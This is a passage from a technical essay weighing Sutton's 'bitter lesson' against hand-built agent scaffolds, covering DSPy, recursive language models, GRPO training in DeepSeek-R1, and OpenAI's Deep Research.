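Search tries many possibilities and evaluates where they lead, while learning adjusts the system using data or experience. Sutton singles out these two because both seem able to use any amount of computation. His first example is the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive, deep search. He notes that learning played little part in it.

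Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice because they compete for researchers' time, researchers get attached to an approach, and built-in knowledge makes methods too complicated to use computation well. He advises building in only "meta-methods" that can discover how the world works, and leaving out what people have already discovered.

### The argument about agents

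Applied to agents, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A scaffold contains its programmers' knowledge of how to do a task.
2. Such knowledge helps at first, then holds the system back, and general methods that use more computation overtake it.
3. End-to-end training is a general method of this sort.
4. Therefore, effort should go into training and not into scaffolds.

People rarely state the third premise, and Sutton himself has doubts about it.

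In June 2025, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called harnesses a crutch in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* and said that "the ideal harness is no harness". He cited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Before these models arrived, engineers built systems that called GPT-4o many times to get similar behaviour. According to Brown, reasoning models could be given the question directly, and the extra structure often made them worse. He expects the scaffolds that people now build around reasoning models to become unnecessary too.

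Even Brown's "no harness" includes tools. He would let a chess-playing model call a program that checks whether a move is legal, but he wouldn't let it take back an illegal move. So he objects to software that does the model's thinking or shields it from its mistakes, but not to software that gives it something to act on.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described it in Latent Space's *Claude Code* (2025) as "raw access to the model". He said a new feature can go into the model, into Claude Code or into a larger setup the user builds around it. Compaction went into Claude Code because the model couldn't yet rewrite its own memory. The team tried several methods, such as truncating old messages, and ended up just asking Claude for a summary. According to *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, a set of notes on a later podcast, the team has a framed copy of Sutton's essay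 on the wall. In the same notes, Cherny estimates that engineering around the model extends its capability by "maybe 10-20%" and says the alternative is to wait for the next model.

Brown and Cherny work for companies that sell models, and Cherny's percentage is a rough guess. In *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age* (2025), Raykar makes the case from the perspective of developers who build on other companies' models. He objects to folders full of prompts for a "planner", a "code reviewer" and so on, because they fix in advance how the work should go. His best example is code search. Early coding assistants cut a project into chunks, picked those that seemed closest to the user's request and put them in the prompt. Newer ones let the model search the project with a tool.

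### How much of a scaffold is knowledge of the task?

In the bug-repair workflow *Agentless*, the fixed order of steps encodes human knowledge of how to debug. But choosing among 40 candidate patches is search in Sutton's sense, and a developer with more computation could raise the number to 400. Sutton's criticism doesn't apply to this part of the scaffold. He doesn't rank learning above search either, since he counts a chess program that hardly learned at all as evidence for his argument.

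Anthropic has since added more of this to Claude Code. In Anthropic's *Office Hours* (2026), Cherny describes "dynamic workflows", in which Claude directs a group of subagents and can add rounds where agents try to find fault with the work. Despite the name, Claude chooses the steps instead of following ones a programmer fixed in advance. Cherny regards this as a form of test-time compute, which is computation spent while the model works on a task rather than during training. Cherny, who is known for a thin scaffold, is now enthusiastic about a rather elaborate one, as long as its purpose is search.

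Search reintroduces some human knowledge, because someone usually has to write the tests or instruct the reviewing model used to pick good candidates.

Much of what remains in a scaffold is neither search nor knowledge of the task. Code that enforces permissions or retries after a crash doesn't encode how to fix a bug or write a report. Raykar expects engineers to remain responsible for retries, reliable execution and interface design. He would also keep subagents and compaction for now, because context windows haven't grown as reliably as other abilities have. The first premise is therefore true of fixed procedures and detailed instructions, but not of much of the rest of the scaffold.

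### When does the knowledge become a limit?

Claude Code provides some evidence for the second premise. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the tool's standing instructions by 80% for its newest models but kept the full text for older ones. Thariq Shihipar said the earlier models had needed a lot of examples. He said removing the examples for the newer models was "extremely helpful" because Claude was more creative than the examples.

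His colleague Cat Wu explained how an instruction can turn from a help into a hindrance. The team found instructions that were right about 90% of the time, such as one to always verify a change to the user interface. Suppose that a model follows such a rule without exception. If the model's own judgement would be right in 70% of cases, the rule adds 20 points. If a later model would be right in 97% of cases, the same rule costs 7 points. (The 70 and 97 are invented.)

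Raykar notes that OpenAI similarly cut the instructions in its Codex tool from about 300 lines to about 100 with the model GPT-5 Codex. Such cuts show only that the deleted text was no longer needed. The stronger claim that it was doing harm rests on testimony from Shihipar and Brown, without published measurements. Anthropic also kept a fifth of its text, and the team now maintains different prompts for different models.

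Drew Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, offers a counterexample from chess. Leela, a program that taught itself from the rules alone, became the best in the world. The developers of Stockfish, an older and more conventional program, then trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest and added it to their search program. Stockfish overtook Leela, and it runs on a phone. Breunig concludes that builders can use what a general method has discovered in a smaller, more specialised system.

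Stockfish is only weak evidence against Sutton. Its developers replaced its hand-made evaluation of positions, which had been its weakness, with a learned network, and they kept its search, a method Sutton also favors. Stockfish does count against the cruder idea that the bigger model always wins. A well-engineered program built around a small model beat a large model while using far less computation, and an agent builder with a limited budget might reasonably hope for the same.

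### Whose knowledge is in the training?

The third premise treats training as the option without human knowledge. Rogers thinks this is a mistake even for ordinary language models. On the hard reading of Sutton's essay, scale is all you need, and she doubts that many language researchers believe this. On the soft reading, approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation, and many people take language models as proof. Rogers points out that Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, which leaves out the knowledge in the training data. Language models depend on vast amounts of text that other people wrote, and she thinks scaling has made this dependence worse. Developers also select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, which she compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of language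 patterns by hand.

Training on agentic tasks escapes some of this criticism because the model learns from its own attempts, but people still have to build the tasks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that make practice environments, such as ones that teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Rogers cites the view of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than the initial training on text.

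An Excel environment still differs from an Excel workflow because its builder decides which spreadsheets matter and what counts as a good one, but leaves the steps to the model. Sutton does not object to people choosing the goal. Breunig worries that they can't choose it well enough. He argues that winning at chess is easy to define, but most organisations he has dealt with struggle to state their objectives at all, and any metric they settle on invites gaming.

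The computer scientist Shimon Whiteson made a broader objection in 2019, which he called the "sweet lesson". As Li recounts in *Three thoughts on the bitter lesson*, Whiteson argued that the methods that scale are themselves human inventions, including self-play, reinforcement learning, and attention, which a language model uses to weigh different parts of its text. Li concludes that human knowledge never left AI but keeps moving upstream, from designing a network's inputs to designing its structure, then its objectives.

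Whiteson is right about the history, but Sutton can agree with nearly all of it, since he wants researchers to build in meta-methods and someone has to invent those. Together, their arguments suggest that it is better to judge a scaffold's components by whether they work across different tasks than by whether a human designed them. Running several attempts in parallel is close to a meta-method, because it would work equally well for debugging, tax law and chemistry. The bitter lesson applies fully to a rule about which file to open first, because that rule is knowledge of one task.

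### What Sutton thinks of language models

Sutton is hard to cite in support of training language models into agents. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to supersede them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

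He uses "experience" to mean that a system acts, sees what happens and learns from the result. A model that predicts text learns what a person would say in a given situation. He thinks it has no goal, because predicting the next word doesn't change anything in the world, and that without a goal no answer is better than another.

Patel replied that one could start with a language model and then let it learn from experience through reinforcement learning. Sutton said this wasn't a bad plan in principle, but that starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice. He speculated that people get locked into the approach. When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton granted that a model can have a goal in mathematics. He thought the physical world was different because the consequences of an action have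 to be learned there.

AlphaGo offers some support to both sides, since it first learned from human games and its successor did better without them. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilisation down a dead end. Brown also sees the parallel with AlphaGo, but he told Latent Space that the last step, self-play without human games, may be hard to repeat. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but most of what people want from an agent isn't a game of that kind.

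End-to-end training, as developers now practise it, does only part of what Sutton wants. The agent has a goal and a reward and learns from the consequences of its actions, but the learning normally stops when the developer releases the model. Sutton wants it to continue for as long as the agent is in use, because the world is too big for anyone to teach in advance and each client and workplace has its own peculiarities. Today's scaffolds make up for the lack of continued learning with memory files and retrieval. Sutton would put that information in the weights, so he would presumably regard these parts of the scaffold as temporary too, though he expects a different method from current agent training to replace them.

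He also told Patel that the bitter lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of research and needn't hold for the next 70.

### Building for the next six months

Someone who accepts all of Sutton's essay can still have good reason to build a scaffold. Sutton concedes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and short-term gains matter to a company with customers. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the finance company Ramp, told Anthropic that his engineers remove scaffolding "over and over again" because the model no longer needs it. He added that the product also has to work today, or there is no business.

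Sutton's trade-off between spending time on building in human knowledge and spending it on making use of computation applies to a laboratory that could do either. It mostly doesn't apply to Ramp, because Anthropic would not do any more training if Ramp's engineers stopped writing scaffolds.

For such a builder, a scaffold's value depends on how long it stays useful compared with how long it takes to write. If a new model will make it obsolete in six months, a scaffold that takes two weeks to build is useful for five and a half months, while one that takes six months is obsolete by the time it is finished. Brown similarly advised developers that a scaffold or a router (which decides which model gets a request) is worth building if it improves the product now, but not if it takes six months to build. Cherny's team works this way. In remarks published by Versolexis, he said that no part of Claude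 Code had existed six months earlier.

Old scaffolding also does harm if it stays in place, as the rule that is right 90% of the time shows. Raykar therefore advises developers to make the hand-crafted parts especially easy to remove. He adds that they can't always simply remove these parts when a new model arrives. For example, when the coding agent Devin moved to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one hand-made workflow replaced another.

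Some of a builder's work can remain useful after the model it was made for is replaced. Brown's example was reinforcement fine-tuning, a service in which a customer supplies tasks and a way of scoring them, and OpenAI uses both to train a model further. When a better model comes out, the customer can use the same data to train that one.

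## What is the case for engineered systems of models?

Ramp's engineers expect to delete the scaffolds they write, but others think that systems built from several parts have a lasting place in AI. In February 2024, Matei Zaharia and colleagues at Berkeley named these "compound AI systems" in an essay, *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems*. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) adopts their definition of such a system as one that handles a task with several interacting components. *Agentless*, with its 40 candidate patches and its tests, is an example.

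*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) represents the simpler kind as a directed acyclic graph, $G = (V, E)$. Each node in $V$ is a module, such as a model call with its prompt template, and an edge $(u, v)$ means that module $v$ receives the output of module $u$. In a self-refine system, for example, one module drafts an answer, another criticises it and a third revises it. Because the graph has no cycles, its designer fixes the number of rounds in advance, which makes the system a workflow.

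### Why add parts to a model?

Engineering can be cheaper than training. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem in 30% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and a test always recognises a correct one, the model will solve $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%, of the problems within five attempts. The developer pays for four extra attempts and a test, whereas going from 30% to 83% by training might take a new generation of models.

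Real attempts are far from independent, though. The model that Golubev and colleagues trained solved 39% of issues with one attempt and only 58.4% with ten. Ten independent attempts would have solved over 99%. The model fell short of that because it nearly always failed on many of the issues.

Added parts can also supply information that the weights lack. A released model's weights stay as they were when training stopped, so information that changes often goes out of date. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) describes the usual remedy, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt. Training before release can't replace this, because the model can't learn prices that haven't been set yet. But a model in a bare loop with a search tool gets the same information, so this argument supports adding tools rather than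 building an elaborate pipeline.

*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) lists memory, reasoning, up-to-date information and the handling of images and sound as weaknesses of standalone LLMs that added components can overcome. Reasoning models have since overcome much of the weakness in reasoning without such components.

Control is a stronger reason. In his talk *Engineering AI Systems That Endure the Bitter Lesson* (2025), the computer scientist Omar Khattab says that privacy shouldn't depend on whether a model follows an instruction. If the code never passes salary records to the module that writes emails, that module can't leak them. A better model reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't rule one out.

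The builder of a system can also decide how much to spend on each request. A workflow like *Agentless* could sample more patches for an important bug than for a trivial one, or use a cheap model for the easy steps.

### Programming with DSPy

These systems are awkward to improve. Developers train a neural network by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the result. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* points out that this calculation doesn't work for a compound system, because its components aren't differentiable. A search engine, for example, has no weights to adjust in this way. Builders therefore used to write and rewrite prompts by hand.

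*DSPy* (2023) introduced a way to automate this. Khattab, who built it as a doctoral student at Stanford, wanted something between ordinary code and plain English, according to a16z's *How Foundation Models Evolved*. A small program that answers questions in two steps looks like this:

```python
class TwoStepQA(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        self.write_query = dspy.ChainOfThought("question -> query")
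        self.respond = dspy.ChainOfThought("context, question -> answer")

    def forward(self, question):
        query = self.write_query(question=question).query
        passages = search(query)
        return self.respond(context=passages, question=question)
```

The two strings with arrows are signatures, which specify a step's inputs and outputs but not how to prompt a model for them. `ChainOfThought` is a module that turns a signature into a model call and has the model reason before it answers. The programmer supplies `search`, an ordinary function that returns passages of text.

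If the question is which river flows through the city where Beethoven was born, the first step might generate the search query "Beethoven birthplace river". The search returns a passage about Bonn, and the second step outputs "the Rhine".

To improve the program, the programmer collects some questions with known answers and writes a metric, here a function that returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. A compiler then fills in the prompts. In a simple version, it runs the program on every question, records the inputs and outputs of both steps, and copies some of the runs that ended in a right answer into the prompts as worked examples. The first step thus gets examples of useful search queries, although nobody has labelled any queries. Later optimisers such as GEPA also rewrite the instructions.

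This is much like the first stage of training in Golubev's experiment, where the team fine-tuned the model on only the successful attempts. DSPy instead puts the successful attempts into the prompt, so it changes $H$ but not $M$.

*DSPy* reports that, within minutes to tens of minutes of compiling, composed modules raised GPT-3.5's score from 33% to 82% in one case study and from 32% to 46% in another. The scores of the much smaller Llama 2 13B rose from 9% to 47% and from 22% to 41%. These gains reflect both the compiler and better-designed programs. The models also date from 2023, and part of the improvement probably came from step-by-step reasoning, which newer models do unprompted.

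### Two early successes

In 2024, a careful interface improved agents' scores, and taking decisions away from the model improved them more. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with the first demonstration that a redesigned interface can substantially raise SWE-bench scores with the same model. SWE-agent let the model choose its own steps and scored 23.2% on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-4o. *Agentless*, which did not leave those choices to the model, scored 38.8% with GPT-4o on the same benchmark.

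That advantage didn't last. With a newer model, the bare loop of *mini-swe-agent* scored nearly twice as high as *Agentless* had. The *Agentless* workflow might still improve the newer model's score, but it is no longer necessary for reaching the old one.

Something similar happened in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of formal tools. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A year later, Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language, so formal tools weren't necessary for results at that level. They are still useful, because a person has to check a proof written in ordinary language. Deep Think also explores several ideas in parallel, which is a kind of search, so it isn't a clear example of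 a single model call replacing a system.

### Khattab's answer to the bitter lesson

These cases seem to support Sutton, and Khattab accepts that search and learning are the way to build intelligence, by which he means the ability to work things out in unfamiliar surroundings. But he thinks people build software for a different purpose, which is to get certain things done reliably and in a way they can understand and control. That is why humans still need software even though they already have general intelligence. An engineer therefore has to decide what the system should search for and learn to do well, even if general methods do the searching and learning.

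He compares the error Sutton describes to premature optimisation, a familiar fault in programming. His example is code that computes a square root by manipulating the bits of a number as one old machine stored them. The programmer should have just asked for a square root, because on another machine the code may give wrong results or run more slowly than the processor's own square-root instruction.

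Khattab thinks long prompts mix the definition of the task with phrases that happened to work on one model, such as the promise of a tip, so a later reader can't tell which is which. He would define the task in a signature, put the standards for success in tests, and use code for tools and the flow of information. Developers can then change the model, the reasoning strategy and the optimiser without a rewrite.

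This answers the objection to hand-written prompts well. It is less convincing on fixed sequences of steps, because Khattab also recommends investing in "essential control flow", and it is hard to know in advance which parts will be essential. The order of steps in *Agentless* probably once looked essential. The two-step program above allows only one search, which is too few for some questions. Someone with a better model would presumably keep the signature `question -> answer` and replace both steps with an agent that searches as often as needed.

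As evidence that good abstractions last, he notes that DSPy and ColBERT, an earlier retrieval project of his, have kept their core design through several generations of models. That shows the design is convenient, but it doesn't measure how DSPy programs perform against a bare loop with the same model.

### Recursive language models

Khattab has since helped develop a system with much less fixed control flow. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) addresses the problem that a model's answers get worse as its prompt gets longer, even if the prompt still fits in the context window. Summarizing the prompt, known as compaction, works poorly when the answer depends on nearly every line, because a summary leaves things out.

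A recursive language model (RLM) stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session. The top-level model, called the root, initially receives only facts about the variable, such as its length and first few characters. It then writes code to examine the text. The code can call a language model on any piece of the text, including inside a loop, and keep the results in other variables. After each round, the root receives only a short extract of what the code printed. The process ends when the code sets a variable named `Final`, whose content becomes the answer. In the notation used earlier, the context function $c$ omits most of the state, and the model has to write programs to read it.

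Suppose the task is to count how many of the several thousand questions in a file are about a place. The root model might split the file into batches, have a second model label the questions in each batch, and count the labels in Python. It never has to read the whole file, and it can start thousands of calls with three lines of code. In many older designs, the model had to write out each subtask in words, which limited it to a handful of subtasks.

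The team tested RLMs on four tasks. CodeQA consists of questions about a code repository, and BrowseComp-Plus requires piecing an answer together from 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires labelling almost every line of a long input and combining the labels, and OOLONG-Pairs requires the same for pairs of entries. The scores below are for GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling the sub-calls in the RLMs. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent, given the input in a file.

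| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, up to two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

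OpenCode does about as well as the RLMs on the first two tasks, so most of the gain there comes from keeping the input out of the prompt. Recursion seems to matter when the answer depends on the whole input, though the RLM's four-point lead over OpenCode on OOLONG is only two tasks out of 50. The only large advantage is on OOLONG-Pairs, a 20-question test that the team designed itself.

The paper calls the RLM's costs comparable to those of other methods. On OOLONG, the RLM with one level of sub-calls cost $0.43 per task on average, three times as much as GPT-5 alone. On BrowseComp-Plus it cost $0.99, less than the $1.50 or more that GPT-5-mini would cost just to process all the documents as input.

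Other tests have given mixed results. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) found that sub-calls helped the open model Qwen3-Coder but mostly hurt GPT-5, whereas in the original paper GPT-5 did better with sub-calls on all four tasks. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested two other models with 20 samples per condition. On OOLONG, the RLM raised DeepSeek v3.2 from 0% to 42.1% and lowered Kimi K2 from 86.6% to 60.0%. Even DeepSeek's gain is doubtful because, according to Wang's own notes on a run that scored zero, the model had found the answers but hadn't put them in the required format. On a simple search for one phrase, DeepSeek alone scored 100% in about 4 seconds, while the RLM scored 85% and took 89 seconds.

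The method also needs some human guidance. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab had to add a warning to Qwen3-Coder's prompt because the model otherwise made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks. On a test of long reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as an RLM, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. The RLM beat the plain model in every subject, scoring 65.6% overall, only after the team added hints on how to divide up the problems. Those hints are human knowledge of the task, which is what Sutton warns about.

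### Training a model for its scaffold

Prime Intellect, which develops software for training agents, reports in *Recursive Language Models* (2026) that GPT-5-mini did worse in mathematics as a recursive language model (RLM) than with an ordinary Python tool, although it could have used Python in exactly the same way. On research questions it also did worse, unless the prompt suggested a strategy. The company attributes this to lack of practice with the scaffold and expects training to fix it. It also considers RLMs closer to the bitter lesson than other ways of managing context, because developers can train a model directly in the scaffold and let it learn what to delegate.

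Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found some early evidence for this. They collected runs in which the large Qwen3-Coder acted as an RLM, removed the failures and fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 of the rest. Although the training tasks were unrelated to the four tests, the small model's scores as an RLM rose by a median of 28%, and it worked more than three times as fast. The training took only 48 processor hours on an H100, a common AI chip. Some of the improvement may come from skills copied from the larger model rather than familiarity with the scaffold.

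A second experiment used reinforcement learning, with no larger model to imitate. Qwen3-4B trained as an RLM on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) that contained two items to find. It also got better at longer inputs than it had seen in training, up to a million tokens with eight items. This is end-to-end training inside a compound system, because the scaffold determined which actions were possible and the model learned from outcomes how to use them.

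*Language Models will be Scaffolds* (Zhang, 2026) argues that an RLM is itself a language model, not just a scaffold around one, because a language model is by definition a function from text to text and need not be a single neural network. Zhang expects the language models people use in the near future to be what they now call scaffolds. DSPy has already adopted RLMs, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Separating the Task from the Model* (Rivest and Miller, 2026) presents them as one more part that a program can use for long inputs.

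If developers train models for the scaffolds that work, a successful compound system also suggests what models will learn next. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, advises governments to watch the research communities that spread innovations in compound systems for early signs of what frontier models will be able to do.

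## How did training take over what scaffolds used to do?

Several techniques began as scaffolding. Someone first used a prompt or a program to get a useful behaviour out of an existing model, and developers later trained models to do it unprompted. The evidence that training worked better is strong for reasoning, decent for web search, and weak for managing context and delegating work.

### Thinking step by step

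Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 to help language models with arithmetic word problems. The user puts a few solved problems in the prompt with the intermediate steps written out. The model then writes steps for the new problem before it answers, and it can use each step to produce the next.

The drawback, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that someone has to write a new prompt for each kind of problem. Kojima and colleagues soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised scores on many benchmarks, though often by less than examples written for the task. The original method also needed a large model. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), Wei's team saw gains only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains of reasoning and did worse than with an ordinary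 prompt.

In 2024, OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason at length without such prompts, but published little about how. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this kind of training much more fully. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with a base model that had learned only from web pages and e-books, and trained it into R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward for correct work, which a program judged by checking final answers to maths problems and running tests on code. It earned an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and its result in separate marked sections. DeepSeek gave it no examples of good reasoning to imitate.

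During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The prompt told the model to think before answering, which is a minimal form of chain-of-thought prompting, but that instruction was there from the start and so can't explain the rise.

Some of the gain had other causes. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens, and accuracy jumped at that point. DeepSeek had also trained the base model on a lot of mathematics and code, which it thinks let the model produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. Some web pages in the base model's training data also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

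### Learning from a group of attempts

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question $q$, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts, $y_1, \dots, y_G$, and a program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group, which is called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

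Suppose the model makes eight attempts. Three succeed and get a reward of 1, and five fail and get 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each success has an advantage of $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29$, and each failure has an advantage of $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 = -0.77$. Training makes the three successful attempts more likely and the five failures less likely.

If only one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt's advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect on the weights. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

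The weights change so as to increase the following quantity, averaged over the group:

$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid q)}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of the attempt under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, making a successful attempt more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further benefit, so one lucky attempt can't change the model too much. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference version.

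Proximal policy optimisation, the older method that GRPO simplifies, needs another network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. GRPO doesn't need that network because it uses the group's average reward instead. But it gives every part of a successful attempt the same credit, including any pointless detours.

The method takes a lot of attempts. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, or more than five million attempts over the whole run.

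### Checking and revising

Another group of scaffolds made models check their work. Self-Refine, from 2023, has the model draft, criticize and revise its answer in rounds. Reflexion, from the same year, has the model write a note about what went wrong after a failed attempt, then adds the note to the prompt for the next one. Both scaffolds guarantee a review, whether or not the model would have started one.

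During training, R1-Zero began to review its work within a single answer. In one example, it was partway through an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over the problem from the beginning. The word "wait" suddenly became more common in its answers, which also grew steadily longer. DeepSeek concludes that the model learned to reflect because reflection led to correct answers.

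R1-Zero plausibly learned to catch its own mistakes during training, but the evidence is mostly that reflection, response length and accuracy increased together. It isn't clear how much of the rise in accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% came from catching mistakes rather than from working in smaller steps. R1-Zero also had no tools, so it could only reconsider its own reasoning, whereas a Reflexion scaffold can include the error message from a failed test in the model's next prompt.

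### Copying a scaffold's successes

Distillation is a more direct way to move a scaffold's behaviour into the weights. Developers run a scaffolded system on many tasks, keep the successful rollouts and train a model to imitate them. The small Qwen model that learned from a larger model's recursive runs is one example. In another, *ParaAgent* (2026) used a system of several agents to produce 10,906 rollouts, fine-tuned a single small model, Qwen3-4B, on them and then continued training it with reinforcement learning.

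Imitation is useful when a model almost never succeeds on its own, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. But a model that only imitates also picks up its examples' weaknesses. DeepSeek had this problem when it built R1, a more usable successor to R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek began by fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The resulting model scored only 59.0% on the AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%, a drop DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%.

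Between its two stages of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also had the model generate many candidate answers and kept the best for further fine-tuning. According to a later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), these answers and some non-reasoning data made up about 800,000 examples. *Agentless* also samples many candidates and selects one, but it has to generate the extra samples every time someone uses it, while DeepSeek generated them once, before release.

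*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) compares both kinds of training with a fixed workflow. The team trained a small model, the orchestrator, to divide problems among other models and tools. After fine-tuning on examples, it averaged 63.43 across benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, while the best fixed workflow averaged 65.76. Reinforcement learning raised the orchestrator's average to 70.48. When it could call only one other model instead of several different ones, however, it averaged 65.54, slightly below the workflow. The gain depended on the models available in the scaffold as well as on the training.

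### Searching the web

Tool use went from prompting to imitation to reinforcement learning. In 2022, ReAct prompted a model to alternate between reasoning and tool calls, which is essentially the agent loop. Toolformer then fine-tuned a model to learn when and how to call a tool. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out that such methods often depend on good demonstrations, which are hard to produce in large numbers. Reinforcement learning can work without them if a program can check the final answer.

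*Search-R1* (2025) applied this to web-style search. The model writes a query between two markers, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues reasoning. Two models trained this way outscored versions that used retrieval-augmented generation by an average of 41% and 20%. These gains are relative, so a 41% improvement on a score of 30% would give about 42%. The comparison is fairer than most in this debate because both sides had the same search system, training data and starting models. *ReSearch* (2025) also taught a model to search, using GRPO and no examples of reasoning to copy.

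Learning to reason doesn't automatically make a model good at agentic work. When DeepSeek trained R1, it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and R1 was not much better than the company's earlier model on software benchmarks. R1 also couldn't use a search engine or a calculator.

### OpenAI's Deep Research

OpenAI launched Deep Research in early 2025. It takes a question, searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes, and writes a report with citations. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, explained how it works in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*.

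Tobin had built agents at a startup as a graph of operations, some of which were calls to a language model. The model could make choices at certain points, but people had fixed the overall sequence. He said this approach produced a prototype quickly but soon failed in real use. It was too hard to anticipate every situation the model might face, and nobody had trained the model to make the decisions the graph required.

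OpenAI built Deep Research by further training its reasoning model o3 on hard browsing tasks that the team had collected, along with other reasoning tasks. The model had a browser and a Python tool and learned its own strategies for using them. Fulford doubts that anyone could write an equally flexible program, because what the agent should do next depends on what it finds. For example, when an interviewer asked when a carmaker would release its next model, Deep Research combined current rumours with the company's past behaviour and advised her to wait a few months. Someone building a graph would have had to anticipate the need to look up past releases.

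This argument rests more on experience than on measurement. Fulford said other search products were less flexible because their developers hadn't trained them end to end, but those products may also have used weaker models. She credited a combination of web access, o3's general ability and the specific training. To separate the effects of these factors, OpenAI would have to compare Deep Research with an ordinary o3 given the same tools, both in a simple loop and in a well-made graph. Fulford and Tobin reported no such comparison. They also didn't say how many tasks they used or how they scored the attempts. The scoring method would be especially interesting because no program can simply mark a long report right or wrong.

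Tobin called high-quality datasets one of the "hidden keys to success", so a lot of human work went into choosing what the model should practise.

Both would keep some hand-written logic. Fulford said a graph makes sense for a predictable workflow, and Tobin would use ordinary code for firm rules, such as keeping the model away from a certain database. The team also designed Deep Research to ask the user clarifying questions before it starts, because people rarely give enough detail in their first request.

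### Compaction and delegation

*Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduces OpenAI's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. Codex could already shorten the history for earlier models, but OpenAI had not trained those models to continue a task from the shortened version. OpenAI says the new model has worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

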